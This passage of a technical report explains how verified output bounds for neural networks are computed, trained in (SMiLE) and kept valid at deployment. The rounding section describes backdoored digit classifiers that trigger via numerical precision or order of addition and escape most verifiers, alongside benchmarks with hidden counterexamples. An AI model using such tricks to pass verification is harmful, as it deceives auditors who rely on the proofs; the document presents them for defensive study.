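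Agarwal's experiment supports less than the theorem states. It used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 on a square. Interval propagation proved this bound on a box covering 49% of the square but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Intervals are loose on large cells, and the experiment did not divide the square into smaller cells. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have been below 0.5 in parts of the square.

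The first argument remains, and it leaves room for envelopes. Agarwal accepts that sound proofs are possible on bounded domains, but adds that showing that such a domain covers the inputs that matter may be harder than carrying out the proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further and argues that any sound formal system leaves some safe cases unproved, no matter how much computing power is available. That can't be true of linear properties of ReLU networks on a bounded polytope, because checking every combination of active and inactive units eventually settles each property. The claim may apply to broader notions of safety, which nobody has written as a linear condition on outputs.

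Supporters of provable safety also have doubts about large networks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They proposed extracting what a network has learned into ordinary code and verifying that code, instead of proving theorems about the network itself.

### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied the less demanding goal of estimating how often a network will fail on inputs from a given distribution, even if failures are too rare to show up in random tests.

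The altered example network, with a narrow tent between 0.8 and 0.802, exceeds the limit of 1.2 on a stretch 0.0016 wide, so an input drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] causes a failure with probability 0.0008. A thousand such inputs contain less than one failure on average, too few for a reliable estimate. *Importance sampling* draws more inputs from places where we suspect failures, then corrects for the extra sampling. If we draw the thousand inputs from between 0.75 and 0.85, about 16 will fail. That interval is a twentieth of the domain, so we divide the observed rate of 1.6% by 20 and get 0.0008, with much less noise.

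In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center used importance sampling to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular rare token. They also tested a method that fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare event. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat random testing.

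Neither method needs cells, so the number of inputs is less of an obstacle, and both can give an informative probability even when every provable bound on the model is vacuous. But the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. If the network had a second tent near x = −0.5, the thousand samples drawn around 0.8 would miss it, and the estimated failure rate would be half the true rate. An envelope on the same domain would have to rise above both tents, wherever they were.

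## Can a network be built so that a simple envelope always holds?

The methods so far look for bounds on a finished network, and the number of cells can be enormous. An engineer who is still designing the network can instead choose simple bounds first and build the network so that its outputs always stay within them. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025) proposed an architecture for this in *SMLE* (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation), which later publications spell SMiLE.

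### The architecture

A SMiLE network has four parts:

1. The *backbone* h, a deep network of almost any kind, turns the input x into a list of numbers z = h(x), the embedding.
2. Two much simpler models compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each number in the list. They can be constants, linear functions or small networks.
3. A *clip* moves any number that lies outside its bounds to the nearer bound.
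4. A linear layer, the *head* g, computes the output as a weighted sum of the clipped numbers plus a constant.

The clip has the formula

z̄ = max(l(x), min(u(x), z)).

With bounds of 0 and 1, for example, an embedding value of 0.4 stays the same and a value of 1.7 becomes 1. Most networks already end in a linear layer, so only the bounds and the clip are new. All four parts train together. Ideally, the backbone learns to produce values between the bounds, and the bounds become wide enough that the clip rarely has any effect.

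Whatever the backbone computes, each clipped number lies between its two bounds. The largest output that the head can produce therefore uses the upper bound wherever the head's weight wᵢ is positive and the lower bound wherever it is negative:

U(x) = b + Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) [over wᵢ > 0] + Σ wᵢlᵢ(x) [over wᵢ < 0],

where b is the head's constant. Swapping the two kinds of bound gives the smallest output, L(x). This is the same substitution that linear bound propagation makes, except that the engineer's chosen models supply the bounds. If l and u are linear, so are L and U, and together they form an envelope that covers the whole domain with a single cell.

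### Checking a specification without the backbone

To check a specification, a solver searches for an input x and a clipped embedding z̄ such that the specification applies to x, z̄ lies between l(x) and u(x), and the output g(z̄) breaks the specification. The backbone's weights don't appear in this problem, because z̄ can take any value between the bounds. If no such pair exists, the specification holds with any backbone.

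If the bounds are linear and the relevant inputs and permitted outputs each form a polytope, every condition is a linear inequality. The check then requires solving one system of linear inequalities for each limit on the output, which takes polynomial time. The corresponding problem for an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete.

The last hidden layer of the example network contains A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 1), and its head computes 2A − B. Adding linear bounds that are wide enough never to clip anything can't prove the limit of 1.2. At x = 0.5, any line that stays above A on the whole domain is at least 0.75, and any line that stays below B is at most 0, so the bounds always allow an output of 1.5. The table shows this approach and two alternatives.

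| Embedding | Bounds that limit the output | Highest possible output | Effect of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, B ≥ x − 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| A and B | A ≤ 0.6, B ≥ 0 | 1.2 | the output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.2 |
| C = ReLU(2A − B) | C ≤ 1 | 1 | none |

The second version passes the check but distorts the network's output. The third adds a hidden unit C that computes the original output, and it passes while computing the same function as the first. Whether a network passes therefore depends on how its last hidden layer represents the function, and training has to find a suitable representation.

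The third version would also be safe with a faulty backbone. If the backbone had the narrow tent between 0.8 and 0.802, C would reach 2 at the tip and the clip would reduce it to 1, even if nobody had found the tent. When the embedding is a single value and the head passes it on unchanged, this is the same as clipping the output, which an engineer can also do to a finished network.

### Searching for counterexamples during training

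A failed check is inconclusive. If A and B both have the constant bounds 0 and 1, for example, the solver can reach an output of 2 with A = 1 and B = 0, the same impossible combination that loosened the interval bounds. Such a counterexample is *spurious*. Francobaldi and Lombardi's method corrects it anyway, because training can change the weights until the solver finds no counterexample of either kind. The procedure is as follows:

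1. Take an ordinary training step to improve accuracy.
2. Search between the bounds for a counterexample, preferably one that breaks the specification badly.
3. Make the smallest change to the head's weights that corrects the most recent counterexamples.
4. When accuracy stops improving, drop step 1 and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no counterexample exists or the procedure reaches its iteration limit.

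In the example, the smallest correction lowers the weight of A and the head's constant by 0.4 each, which gives 1.6A − B − 0.4. The counterexample now produces exactly 1.2, the most that any choice between the bounds can produce. The specification holds, but the output at x = 0.5 has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Each further training step to recover the lost accuracy would need a new search.

Francobaldi and Lombardi have no proof that the procedure always succeeds, and a run that reaches the iteration limit provides no guarantee. All the networks in their experiments reached zero violations. Their proofs do not cover floating-point error, which they leave to future work.

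In the doctoral thesis *SMILE*, Francobaldi (2026) trained two-input networks without any specification, checked each against ten specifications, and found that about 15% of the counterexamples were spurious. Ordinary training had widened the bounds, since wide bounds leave the backbone free to fit the data. Adding a penalty for wide bounds reduced the spurious share to below 2% in the best cases, without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

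The thesis also compares this check with exact verification of a plain network by a general-purpose solver. The check between the simple bounds always finished, and its running time didn't depend on the size of the backbone. Exact verification often ran out of time on the larger networks. This comparison makes exact verification look harder than it is, because specialised verifiers can handle the ACAS Xu networks, which have far more ReLUs than the 72 in the thesis's largest backbone.

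Training can also make the lower bound rise above the upper one. If l = 0.7 and u = 0.5, then min(u, z) is at most 0.5, and the clip returns 0.7 for every z. The guarantee still holds because the solver's constraints allow for this case. But the clipped embedding value no longer depends on the backbone, so the backbone receives no training signal through it. If this happens to many values at once, training fails.

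### Results for limits on single outputs

The 2025 experiments included nine synthetic tasks, in which a network had to predict powers of the sum of two, four or eight inputs. Each task had six randomly generated specifications, which limited the outputs whenever the inputs met certain linear conditions. Some of these limits contradicted the data, so no method could both satisfy them and predict perfectly. The average R² was 0.814 with constant bounds and 0.819 with linear ones. On 25 real time series, where the specification limited the change between consecutive predictions, constant bounds did slightly better (0.958 against 0.953).

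More flexible bounds therefore made almost no difference to accuracy. But these scores do not measure how closely the bounds follow the network. A limit such as 1.2 only requires the upper function to stay below it, so a very wide envelope can meet it.

On the synthetic tasks, the networks also had a *selector*, which tests whether the specification applies to the current input. If it doesn't, the selector bypasses the bounds and sends the embedding to a second head. The selector thus divides the domain into two cells, and the bounds constrain the network in only one of them.

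Francobaldi and Lombardi compared SMiLE with two simpler approaches. The first corrects the training data so that every example obeys the specification, then trains an ordinary network on it. In the worst cases, the resulting network's outputs broke the specification on more than 50% of test inputs. The second trains an ordinary network and moves each prediction to the nearest permitted output. This guarantees that every output obeys the specification, but it can be slow. When the task was to assign several labels to each item and certain pairs of labels were forbidden, each correction required solving a combinatorial problem, and predictions took up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times as long as with a plain network. A SMiLE network took about twice as long as a plain one. For a simple numerical limit, correcting the output is fast, so SMiLE has little speed advantage.

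### Specifications that compare two inputs

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, extended the method to specifications about pairs of inputs:

- *Monotonicity*: the output must not fall when a chosen feature rises.
- *Robustness*: if no feature changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most ε.
- *Fairness*: if only a protected feature such as race changes, the output changes by at most ε.

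The solver now looks for two inputs and a clipped embedding for each. This is a much stricter test of the bounds, because the two inputs may be identical. The solver can take the same x twice and choose the embedding that gives U(x) the first time and the one that gives L(x) the second time. A robustness or fairness specification therefore passes only if

U(x) − L(x) ≤ ε for every x in the domain.

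The envelope's gap can never exceed ε. Exact monotonicity would require ε = 0, but then the envelope would have no gap and the backbone could not influence the output. Francobaldi therefore allows a small tolerance, so a network that passes may still decrease slightly as its input rises.

The original training procedure failed on these specifications because it changed only the head and left the bounds far apart. The head could give similar outputs at opposite corners of a large box only by becoming almost constant. The new procedure also adjusts the bounds. It first trains the backbone and both bounding models to predict the data, and penalises bounds that cross. Without this phase, tightening the bounds where they were wide often made them cross where they were already narrow. The main phase then trains for accuracy with a penalty on the current counterexample, and the penalty grows while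 the violation remains. A final phase removes the remaining violations. To save time, the solver accepts any counterexample it finds quickly, but the final guarantee still requires a complete search that finds none.

Every network that Francobaldi and colleagues report passed this final search. For monotonicity, they used nine one-input functions that rise overall, though eight dip along the way. The networks followed each function where it rose and flattened out where it fell, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For fairness, the networks predicted reoffending, law school admission and local crime rates, with race as the protected feature. SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, a training method designed for fairness, and race had a similar or smaller effect on its output. CertiFair provides no guarantee for the finished network. The SMiLE guarantee covers only a direct change to the race feature,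 so it doesn't rule out unequal treatment through features correlated with race.

### Certifying a prediction with one comparison

The robustness test used a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST as zero or not zero. The network outputs a score, and a positive score means "zero". The specification required that changing every pixel by up to δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, not change the score by more than ε.

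This leads to a very fast *rejection rule*. If the score is above ε or below −ε, the network certifies its answer, and otherwise it warns the user. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most δ per pixel, and the altered image scores 1.4, with ε = 1. The original image must have scored at least 0.4, so the attack can't have changed the answer. If the altered image scored 0.6, the original could have scored as low as −0.4, so the rule would reject the prediction. One comparison is enough because the solver has already proved the specification for every possible image.

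Francobaldi and colleagues compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to have tight propagated bounds around each training image. CROWN-IBP has to compute new bounds for each image it certifies. On the test images, prediction and certification together took 11.20 seconds with CROWN-IBP and 0.03 seconds with SMiLE. An ordinary network took 0.02 seconds without certifying anything. SMiLE also took about half as long to train as CROWN-IBP.

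Building in the envelope lowered accuracy. In the table, *clean* accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, and *verified* accuracy is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies. The SMiLE figures are averages over three values of ε.

| Largest pixel change δ | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, verified | SMiLE, clean | SMiLE, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
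| 0.01 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 98.80% | 97.57% |
| 0.05 | 99.70% | 99.20% | 97.87% | 94.33% |
| 0.10 | 99.60% | 99.00% | 95.87% | 90.57% |

The 90.57% figure is weak evidence that the method can certify useful predictions, because only about a tenth of MNIST digits are zeros. A program that always answered "not zero" would be right about 90% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. The results for smaller perturbations are better evidence. In the thesis, reducing ε from 1.25 to 0.75 at δ = 0.1 narrowed the rejection zone, but it lowered clean accuracy from 97.2% to 94.4% and barely changed verified accuracy.

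Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the strength of the guarantee. CROWN-IBP trains a network to be robust near the training images, while SMiLE must satisfy its specification on every possible image, including the vast majority that look like noise.

Because the bounds in this test were linear, applying the head directly to the lower bounds gives a linear function of the pixels, G(x) = g(l(x)). Both G(x) and the network's score lie in the envelope, so they differ by at most ε on every image. When the score is more than ε away from zero, G(x) must therefore have the same sign. This means every certified answer is the one the linear classifier G would give. The deep backbone can still affect which answers are certified and what the network answers without a certificate.

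### Imposed and discovered envelopes

Cutting a finished network's domain into smaller cells tightens the envelope without changing the outputs. But in a SMiLE network the envelope is part of the function's definition, so bounds that are too narrow change the outputs. No two lines less than 2/3 apart can enclose the example network on [−1, 1]. A SMiLE network whose linear output bounds are closer than that could not reproduce it, however large the backbone.

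This is how SMiLE avoids the enormous numbers of cells that some networks need. It never has to approximate a complicated function closely with a simple one, because its network can only compute functions that fit between the bounds. The approach suits tasks where a loose limit is enough, or where a simple model already comes close to the right answer. It is no use to an auditor assessing somebody else's finished network, since adding the bounds usually requires retraining it.

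Using more cells could constrain the backbone less. Training can adjust the bounding models only if they are differentiable, so the same method can't learn the tests of an ordinary decision tree. But an engineer could fix the tests in advance and train a pair of linear bounds for each leaf, in effect extending the selector from two cells to many. The published experiments used only constants, linear functions and networks with one hidden layer as bounds.

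Francobaldi lists other limits. SMiLE needs inputs of a fixed size, so it doesn't yet handle text of varying length. It works only for supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct answer, and not for controllers that learn by trial and error. It can't enforce specifications that relate the output directly to the input, such as a differential equation. The backbones in the experiments were small by current standards. The one for recognising zeros had six convolutional layers with at most 32 filters each, and those for the fairness tasks had two hidden layers of 32 units. A larger backbone would not make the check harder, but it is an open question whether training would still find accurate networks that pass it.

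## What must hold for the bound to apply to the deployed system?

An envelope is a theorem about a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs. The deployed system is a program that receives sensor readings or form fields, converts them, runs the network on particular hardware and acts on the result. The theorem applies to this program only if several conditions hold, and most of them can fail without a visible error.

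### Cells that cover every input

Every input that can arrive must lie in some cell. Suppose a program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten cells by starting at 0 and adding 0.1 ten times. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the total is 0.9999999999999999. The last cell stops just short of 1, so a full-scale sensor reading of 1 lies in no cell. A safer program stores each border once, uses that number for both neighbouring cells, and sets the outermost borders equal to the ends of the domain.

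Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that when the splitting procedure of one verifier, VERAPAK, divides a box, the pieces cover the whole box. They modelled the procedure in Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking, and showed that the pieces lie inside the original box, overlap only at their borders, and have the same total volume as the box. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds, so they also ran the Python code on many generated boxes and tested the same conditions.

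An input exactly on a border belongs to both neighbouring cells. If the verifier included the border in each cell, both pairs of bounds hold there and the system can use either pair.

The system needs an explicit rule for inputs outside the domain, because the simple functions may not be valid bounds beyond their cells. For instance, x is a valid lower function for the example network on the cell from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 it gives 2 while the network returns 1. The system can pass such an input to the fallback, or it can replace the input with the nearest point of the domain before running the network. Replacement keeps the output within the envelope, but the output is then computed for a different situation from the real one. Computers often store invalid readings as a special value, "not a number", for which every ordering comparison is false. A test that rejects inputs below −1 or above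 1 therefore lets this value through, so the test needs to accept only inputs between −1 and 1.

Guarantees for image networks usually cover only small regions around known images, so a new photograph can look ordinary and still fall outside those regions.

### The same preprocessing and the same weights

Most systems convert their raw inputs before the network receives them. Suppose a sensor reading r runs from 0 to 100 and the program computes x = (r − 50)/50. If a software update changes the formula to (r − 40)/40, a reading of 50 becomes x = 0.25 instead of 0, and the example network's output rises from 0 to 0.5. The envelope still holds for the network, but each cell now corresponds to different readings. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between real quantities and the network's numbers the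 *embedding gap*.

Including the conversion in the analysis solves this problem. Scaling is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it can become the network's first layer, and the cells can be ranges of actual readings. The same applies to any conversion of the output. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the full argument as three proofs: that the network has a certain property, that the network with its conversions therefore has a corresponding property in real units, and that the whole program therefore meets its requirement.

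The weights must also be the ones that the verifier analysed. If fine-tuning raised the first output weight of the example network from 2 to 2.3, the output at x = 1 would rise from 1 to 1.3 and exceed the limit of 1.2. Retraining and compression also void an envelope, even if the retraining repeats the original procedure. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run on different platforms produced accuracies up to 2.9% apart. To detect such changes, the system can store a cryptographic hash of the analysed weight file with the envelope. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, so the system can refuse to use the envelope when the deployed file's hash differs from the stored one.

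Verifiers generally read networks in a standard format called ONNX, and engineers often convert networks to it through a largely manual process that nobody has verified. The software that runs the network may also merge layers to save time.

An envelope can sometimes be reused after the network's weights change. If a verifier proves that the new network's output is within η of the old one's everywhere in the domain, then lowering every lower function and raising every upper function by η gives a valid envelope for the new network. With η = 0.1, the example's upper bound rises from 1 to 1.1, which is still below the limit. This proof compares two networks, and until recently the standard query format could refer to only one at a time. Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can handle several.

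### Rounding and the order of addition

Proofs usually concern real numbers, but most networks run in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but above that it represents only even ones.

Suppose someone adds four constants to the example network's output: −16,777,216, −1, 16,777,216 and 1. They sum to zero, so the network's mathematical function is unchanged and the proof that its output never exceeds 1 still holds. But a computer that sums the constants from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent the first result, −16,777,217, so it rounds it to −16,777,216. Adding 16,777,216 then gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. The deployed output is therefore f(x) + 1, which reaches 2. If the computer cancels the two large numbers first, or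 uses 64-bit arithmetic, it gets the correct sum of 0.

Engineers often can't control the order in which numbers are added, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and some software changes its algorithm depending on the workload.

Floating-point error can also invalidate a verifier's claims about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about an existing trained network. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

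In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added units that work like the four constants above to a classifier of handwritten digits. These units detect the numerical precision or the order of addition and switch on a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched off one of the backdoors.

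Szász and colleagues tested the order-based backdoors in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and number of images processed together. They also ran ten verifier configurations on the networks, including several from the CROWN and DeepPoly families.

| What switches the backdoor on | Environments where it switched on | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | every test at the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
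| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor never switched on in these environments, but another environment could trigger it. An attacker built these networks deliberately, and rounding error in an honestly trained network is usually tiny, so the experiment matters most to someone who accepts a network from a supplier they don't trust.

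### Outward rounding and safety margins

Careful verifiers use *outward rounding*, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. When such a verifier adds the four constants from left to right, it bounds the first sum between −16,777,218 and −16,777,216, the next between −2 and 0, and the last between −1 and 1. This last range contains both the exact answer, 0, and the deployed answer, 1, so the verifier correctly fails to prove the limit. But a verifier that cancels the large numbers first never needs to round, so it gets exactly 0 and wrongly proves the limit.

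Szász and colleagues proved that, in general, outward rounding covers the exact result and the floating-point result for the order of operations the verifier used, but may miss the result for another order. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They advise fixing the deployed system's order, precision and rounding rules and having the verifier follow them exactly.

Another remedy is a margin large enough for every order. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error of adding n numbers, whatever the order, by approximately

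(n − 1) · u · (sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, the error is at most 0.006. For the four constants the formula gives about 6, which is far too wide to prove a limit of 1.2 and so exposes the trick. A full analysis also has to include the rounding of products and carry each layer's error through the later weights. The formula doesn't cover convolution algorithms that avoid adding up the products directly, such as those based on Fourier transforms.

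The example network has a margin of 0.2, which is ample for ordinary rounding, but rounding can matter when the output is very close to the limit. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. Under the stricter 2026 rule described by Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample overturns a proof only if its input meets the conditions exactly and its output breaks the limit without any tolerance, as computed by one fixed version of the software. They note that borderline cases may still come out differently elsewhere. An engineer can avoid such disputes by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.19, which leaves room for rounding.

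Integers add up to the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. Many compressed networks already use 8-bit integers for speed. If the deployed network uses integers, the verifier has to analyse that integer network itself, which requires different methods from those for real numbers.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complex programs and have bugs. Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody knows a counterexample.

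Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples that are very hard to find. They trained each network to misclassify certain planted points and to resist attacks everywhere else, then kept only the points that strong automated attacks failed to find. In the two networks they examined closely, where inputs ran from −1 to 1, moving a planted point by less than 0.001 on average was enough to restore the correct answer. They ended up with 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and mixed them with ordinary properties so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

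Three established verifiers reported proofs of some of these false properties. On one network with average pooling, which replaces patches of an image with their averages, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of all nine when it split on units. The cause was a library that assumed the patches always sat edge to edge. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, used the same library and reported the same false proofs, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. The library's developers have since fixed it.

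The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs of 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. In the 2023 competition, it had also reported proving an entire vision transformer benchmark, but the organisers later found that result unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property was false, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug.

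Verification tools still make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. An unfinished tool did so 955 times. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and settled 3,164 properties correctly.

### Certificates that anyone can check

Proving that a mature verifier has no bugs is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning steps, and a much smaller program, the *proof checker*, can confirm each step. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this is worthwhile only if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and provides strong guarantees.

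The example network has a short certificate. The network's output is 2A − B, where A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 1), and the verifier splits the domain at 0.

- On [−1, 0], the weights imply A ≤ 0 and −B ≤ 0. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2A − B ≤ 0.
- On [0, 1], they imply A − x ≤ 0 and 2x − B ≤ 1. Adding twice the first to the second gives 2A − B ≤ 1.

The certificate consists of the cut and the multipliers, 2 and 1, for each cell. The checker confirms that the inequalities hold on the cell, that no multiplier is negative, that the sums are correct, and that the cells cover the domain. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the cut or the multipliers.

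The same arithmetic can rule out the case in which A is inactive and B is active, which requires x ≤ 0 and −2x ≤ −1. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that multipliers producing such a contradiction exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, describes certificates of both kinds that a checker can confirm with exact fractions, and proves that certificates for all the cells together certify the whole domain.

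A proof that uses an envelope has two parts. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes certificates with the same structure, but with a simplified network in place of the envelope. One part proves that the simplified network meets the specification, and the other proves that its possible outputs include all those of the original network. If the specification changes, only the first part needs a new proof.

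Certifying large networks is still difficult because a proof needs an entry for every cell, which could mean millions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. *PICID* (2025) notes that only one checker for network proofs was known to have been formally proved correct, and that it was limited to small networks because it lacked support for basic optimisations. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require certificates for every claimed proof. Even a perfect certificate covers only the network that the checker reads, usually in exact arithmetic, so the margin for rounding is still necessary.

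### Proving a bound about secret weights

A checker needs the weights, but the owner may be unwilling to reveal them. They may be a trade secret, or they may leak information about the people in the training data, such as a hospital's patients. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, applied it to the linear bounds that CROWN computes. Their system, PANDA, works as follows:

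1. The owner runs CROWN on the secret network, using rounded numbers.
2. The owner publishes a *commitment* to the weights and to every intermediate result. A commitment is like a sealed envelope in the everyday sense: it hides its contents, but the owner can't change them later.
3. The owner produces a cryptographic proof that the committed numbers follow from one another by CROWN's rules.
4. An auditor checks the proof without learning the weights.

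The third step includes proving that each unit's enclosing lines are valid. For a smooth unit such as tanh, PANDA checks each line at four points: the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The distance between line and curve can be smallest only at one of these points, so four comparisons are enough to check the whole range.

Each proof in the experiments covered a small region around one input. The table gives average compute use on a single processor core. The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters.

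| Network | CROWN alone | Creating the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question classifier | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digit classifier, 4 layers, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digit classifier, 4 layers, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

An earlier system could handle networks of only about 100 parameters. An envelope needs a bound for every cell, so at the rate for the ReLU digit classifier, 1,000 cells would take about 63 hours on one core and produce 17 GB of proofs, unless some of the work could be shared between proofs.

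The measured program also used versions of the cryptographic components that don't yet hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the hiding versions would be slower by a small constant factor. PANDA reveals the number and size of the layers. It proves bounds for the rounded calculation, not for the floating-point network. In the tests, it confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed, which suggests but doesn't prove that rounding is harmless. Another system, Azkaban, provably accounts for rounding, but its proofs are slower and larger.

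The commitment fixes which weights the proof covers, but the owner could still use a different network to answer customers. Preventing this requires either a further proof that each answer came from the committed weights or an inspector with access to the running system.

### What a valid bound leaves open

Even when all these conditions hold, the specification may be too weak. For example, one property specified for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is that they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network that always advised a turn towards the other aircraft would satisfy this property.

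The envelope also bounds the network's output only for the sensor reading it receives, which may differ from the true value. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses the input within a cell, whereas a probabilistic guarantee would cover only random choices. But it doesn't protect against a falsified reading. If the true value is 0.9 and an attacker changes the reading to −0.5, the example network returns 0, as its envelope predicts, although the correct reading would have produced 1. If the sensor's error is at most 0.1, we can still bound the output for the true value. For example, a reading of 0.2 means that the true value is between 0.1 and 0.3, where the network's output is between 0.2 and 0.6. This calculation needs a trustworthy limit on the sensor's error, which no analysis of the network can supply, though comparing several sensors during operation may reveal some faults.

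Finally, a limit on each output doesn't limit the combined effect of a sequence of outputs. Suppose the network opens a valve that adds at most 1.2 litres a second to a 60-litre tank with no drain. Every action obeys the limit, yet the tank can overflow after 50 seconds. To rule this out, the engineer has to analyse the network together with a model of the equipment. If the controller acts once a second and its upper function is 0 whenever the tank holds more than 58.8 litres, a tank that holds at most 60 litres will still hold at most 60 a second later. Repeating the argument shows that the tank never overflows.

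This property is called *forward invariance*, meaning that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. The competition's benchmark on safety certificates for controllers tests it by merging the controller, the equations of motion and a network that marks out the safe states into one large network. The verifier must then prove the property for every state within fixed bounds. The proof also assumes that the equations describe the deployed system. In the tank example, it no longer applies if the valve sticks open or someone else adds water.

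## What can the envelope do while the system runs?

In the tank example, the system doesn't need the envelope once the valve is operating, because the proof already covers every level the tank can reach. The same is true whenever an envelope meets the specification in every cell. The running system still has to reject inputs from outside the domain and confirm that the weights haven't changed, but it doesn't need to store the cells.

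If the proof succeeds in only some cells, the envelope can act as a *gate* at runtime, selecting either the network or the fallback for each input. An engineer can also compare each output with the envelope to detect faults, or clip the outputs to a range, as a SMiLE network does with its embedding.

### A gate in front of the network

Suppose the example network's limit is still 1.2 and each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. For each input x, the gate evaluates the upper function u(x). If u(x) is at most 1.2, the network's output is certainly within the limit and the system can use it. Otherwise, the system calls the fallback.

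| Envelope | Upper function | Inputs that go to the fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, linear propagation | x + 1 | above 0.2 | 40% |
| One cell, fitted line plus its error | (2x + 2)/3 | above 0.8 | 10% |
| Two cells, linear propagation | 0, then 1 | none | 0% |

The network meets its specification everywhere, so all of these fallback calls are unnecessary. They come from slack in the envelope, and one extra cut removes them. How often each gate calls the fallback also depends on which inputs the system receives. If every input lay between 0.5 and 1, the first gate would always call the fallback and the second would call it 40% of the time.

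A simpler way to check this specification is to run the network and compare its output with 1.2. This needs no envelope and never calls the fallback unnecessarily. A gate is useful when the output alone doesn't show whether it is acceptable. For example, the advice "turn left" might be acceptable only if a large reference table gives the same advice, and the running system may have no room for the table. A gate also works without running the network, unlike SMiLE's rejection rule, which needs the score. An engineer can therefore work out in advance where the system will need its fallback.

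### Finding the current cell

If the cells are boxes produced by repeated cuts, the gate can store them as a decision tree. For each input it does the following:

1. Check that every feature is a valid number within the domain. If not, call the fallback.
2. Starting at the root of the tree, compare one feature with a threshold, follow the matching branch, and repeat until reaching a leaf.
3. Evaluate the leaf's upper function at the input and compare the result with the limit.

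With d features, the first step takes 2d comparisons and the last takes about d multiplications. The second takes one comparison per level of the tree, and a balanced tree with N leaves has about log₂ N levels. A balanced tree with 3.5 million leaves, the number of boxes Mathiesen and colleagues examined in their largest experiment, would need only 22 comparisons. But verifiers make the smallest cells where the proof is hard, so their trees can be lopsided, and a controller with a strict deadline has to allow for the longest branch. If the cuts are slanted, each test needs up to d multiplications instead of one comparison.

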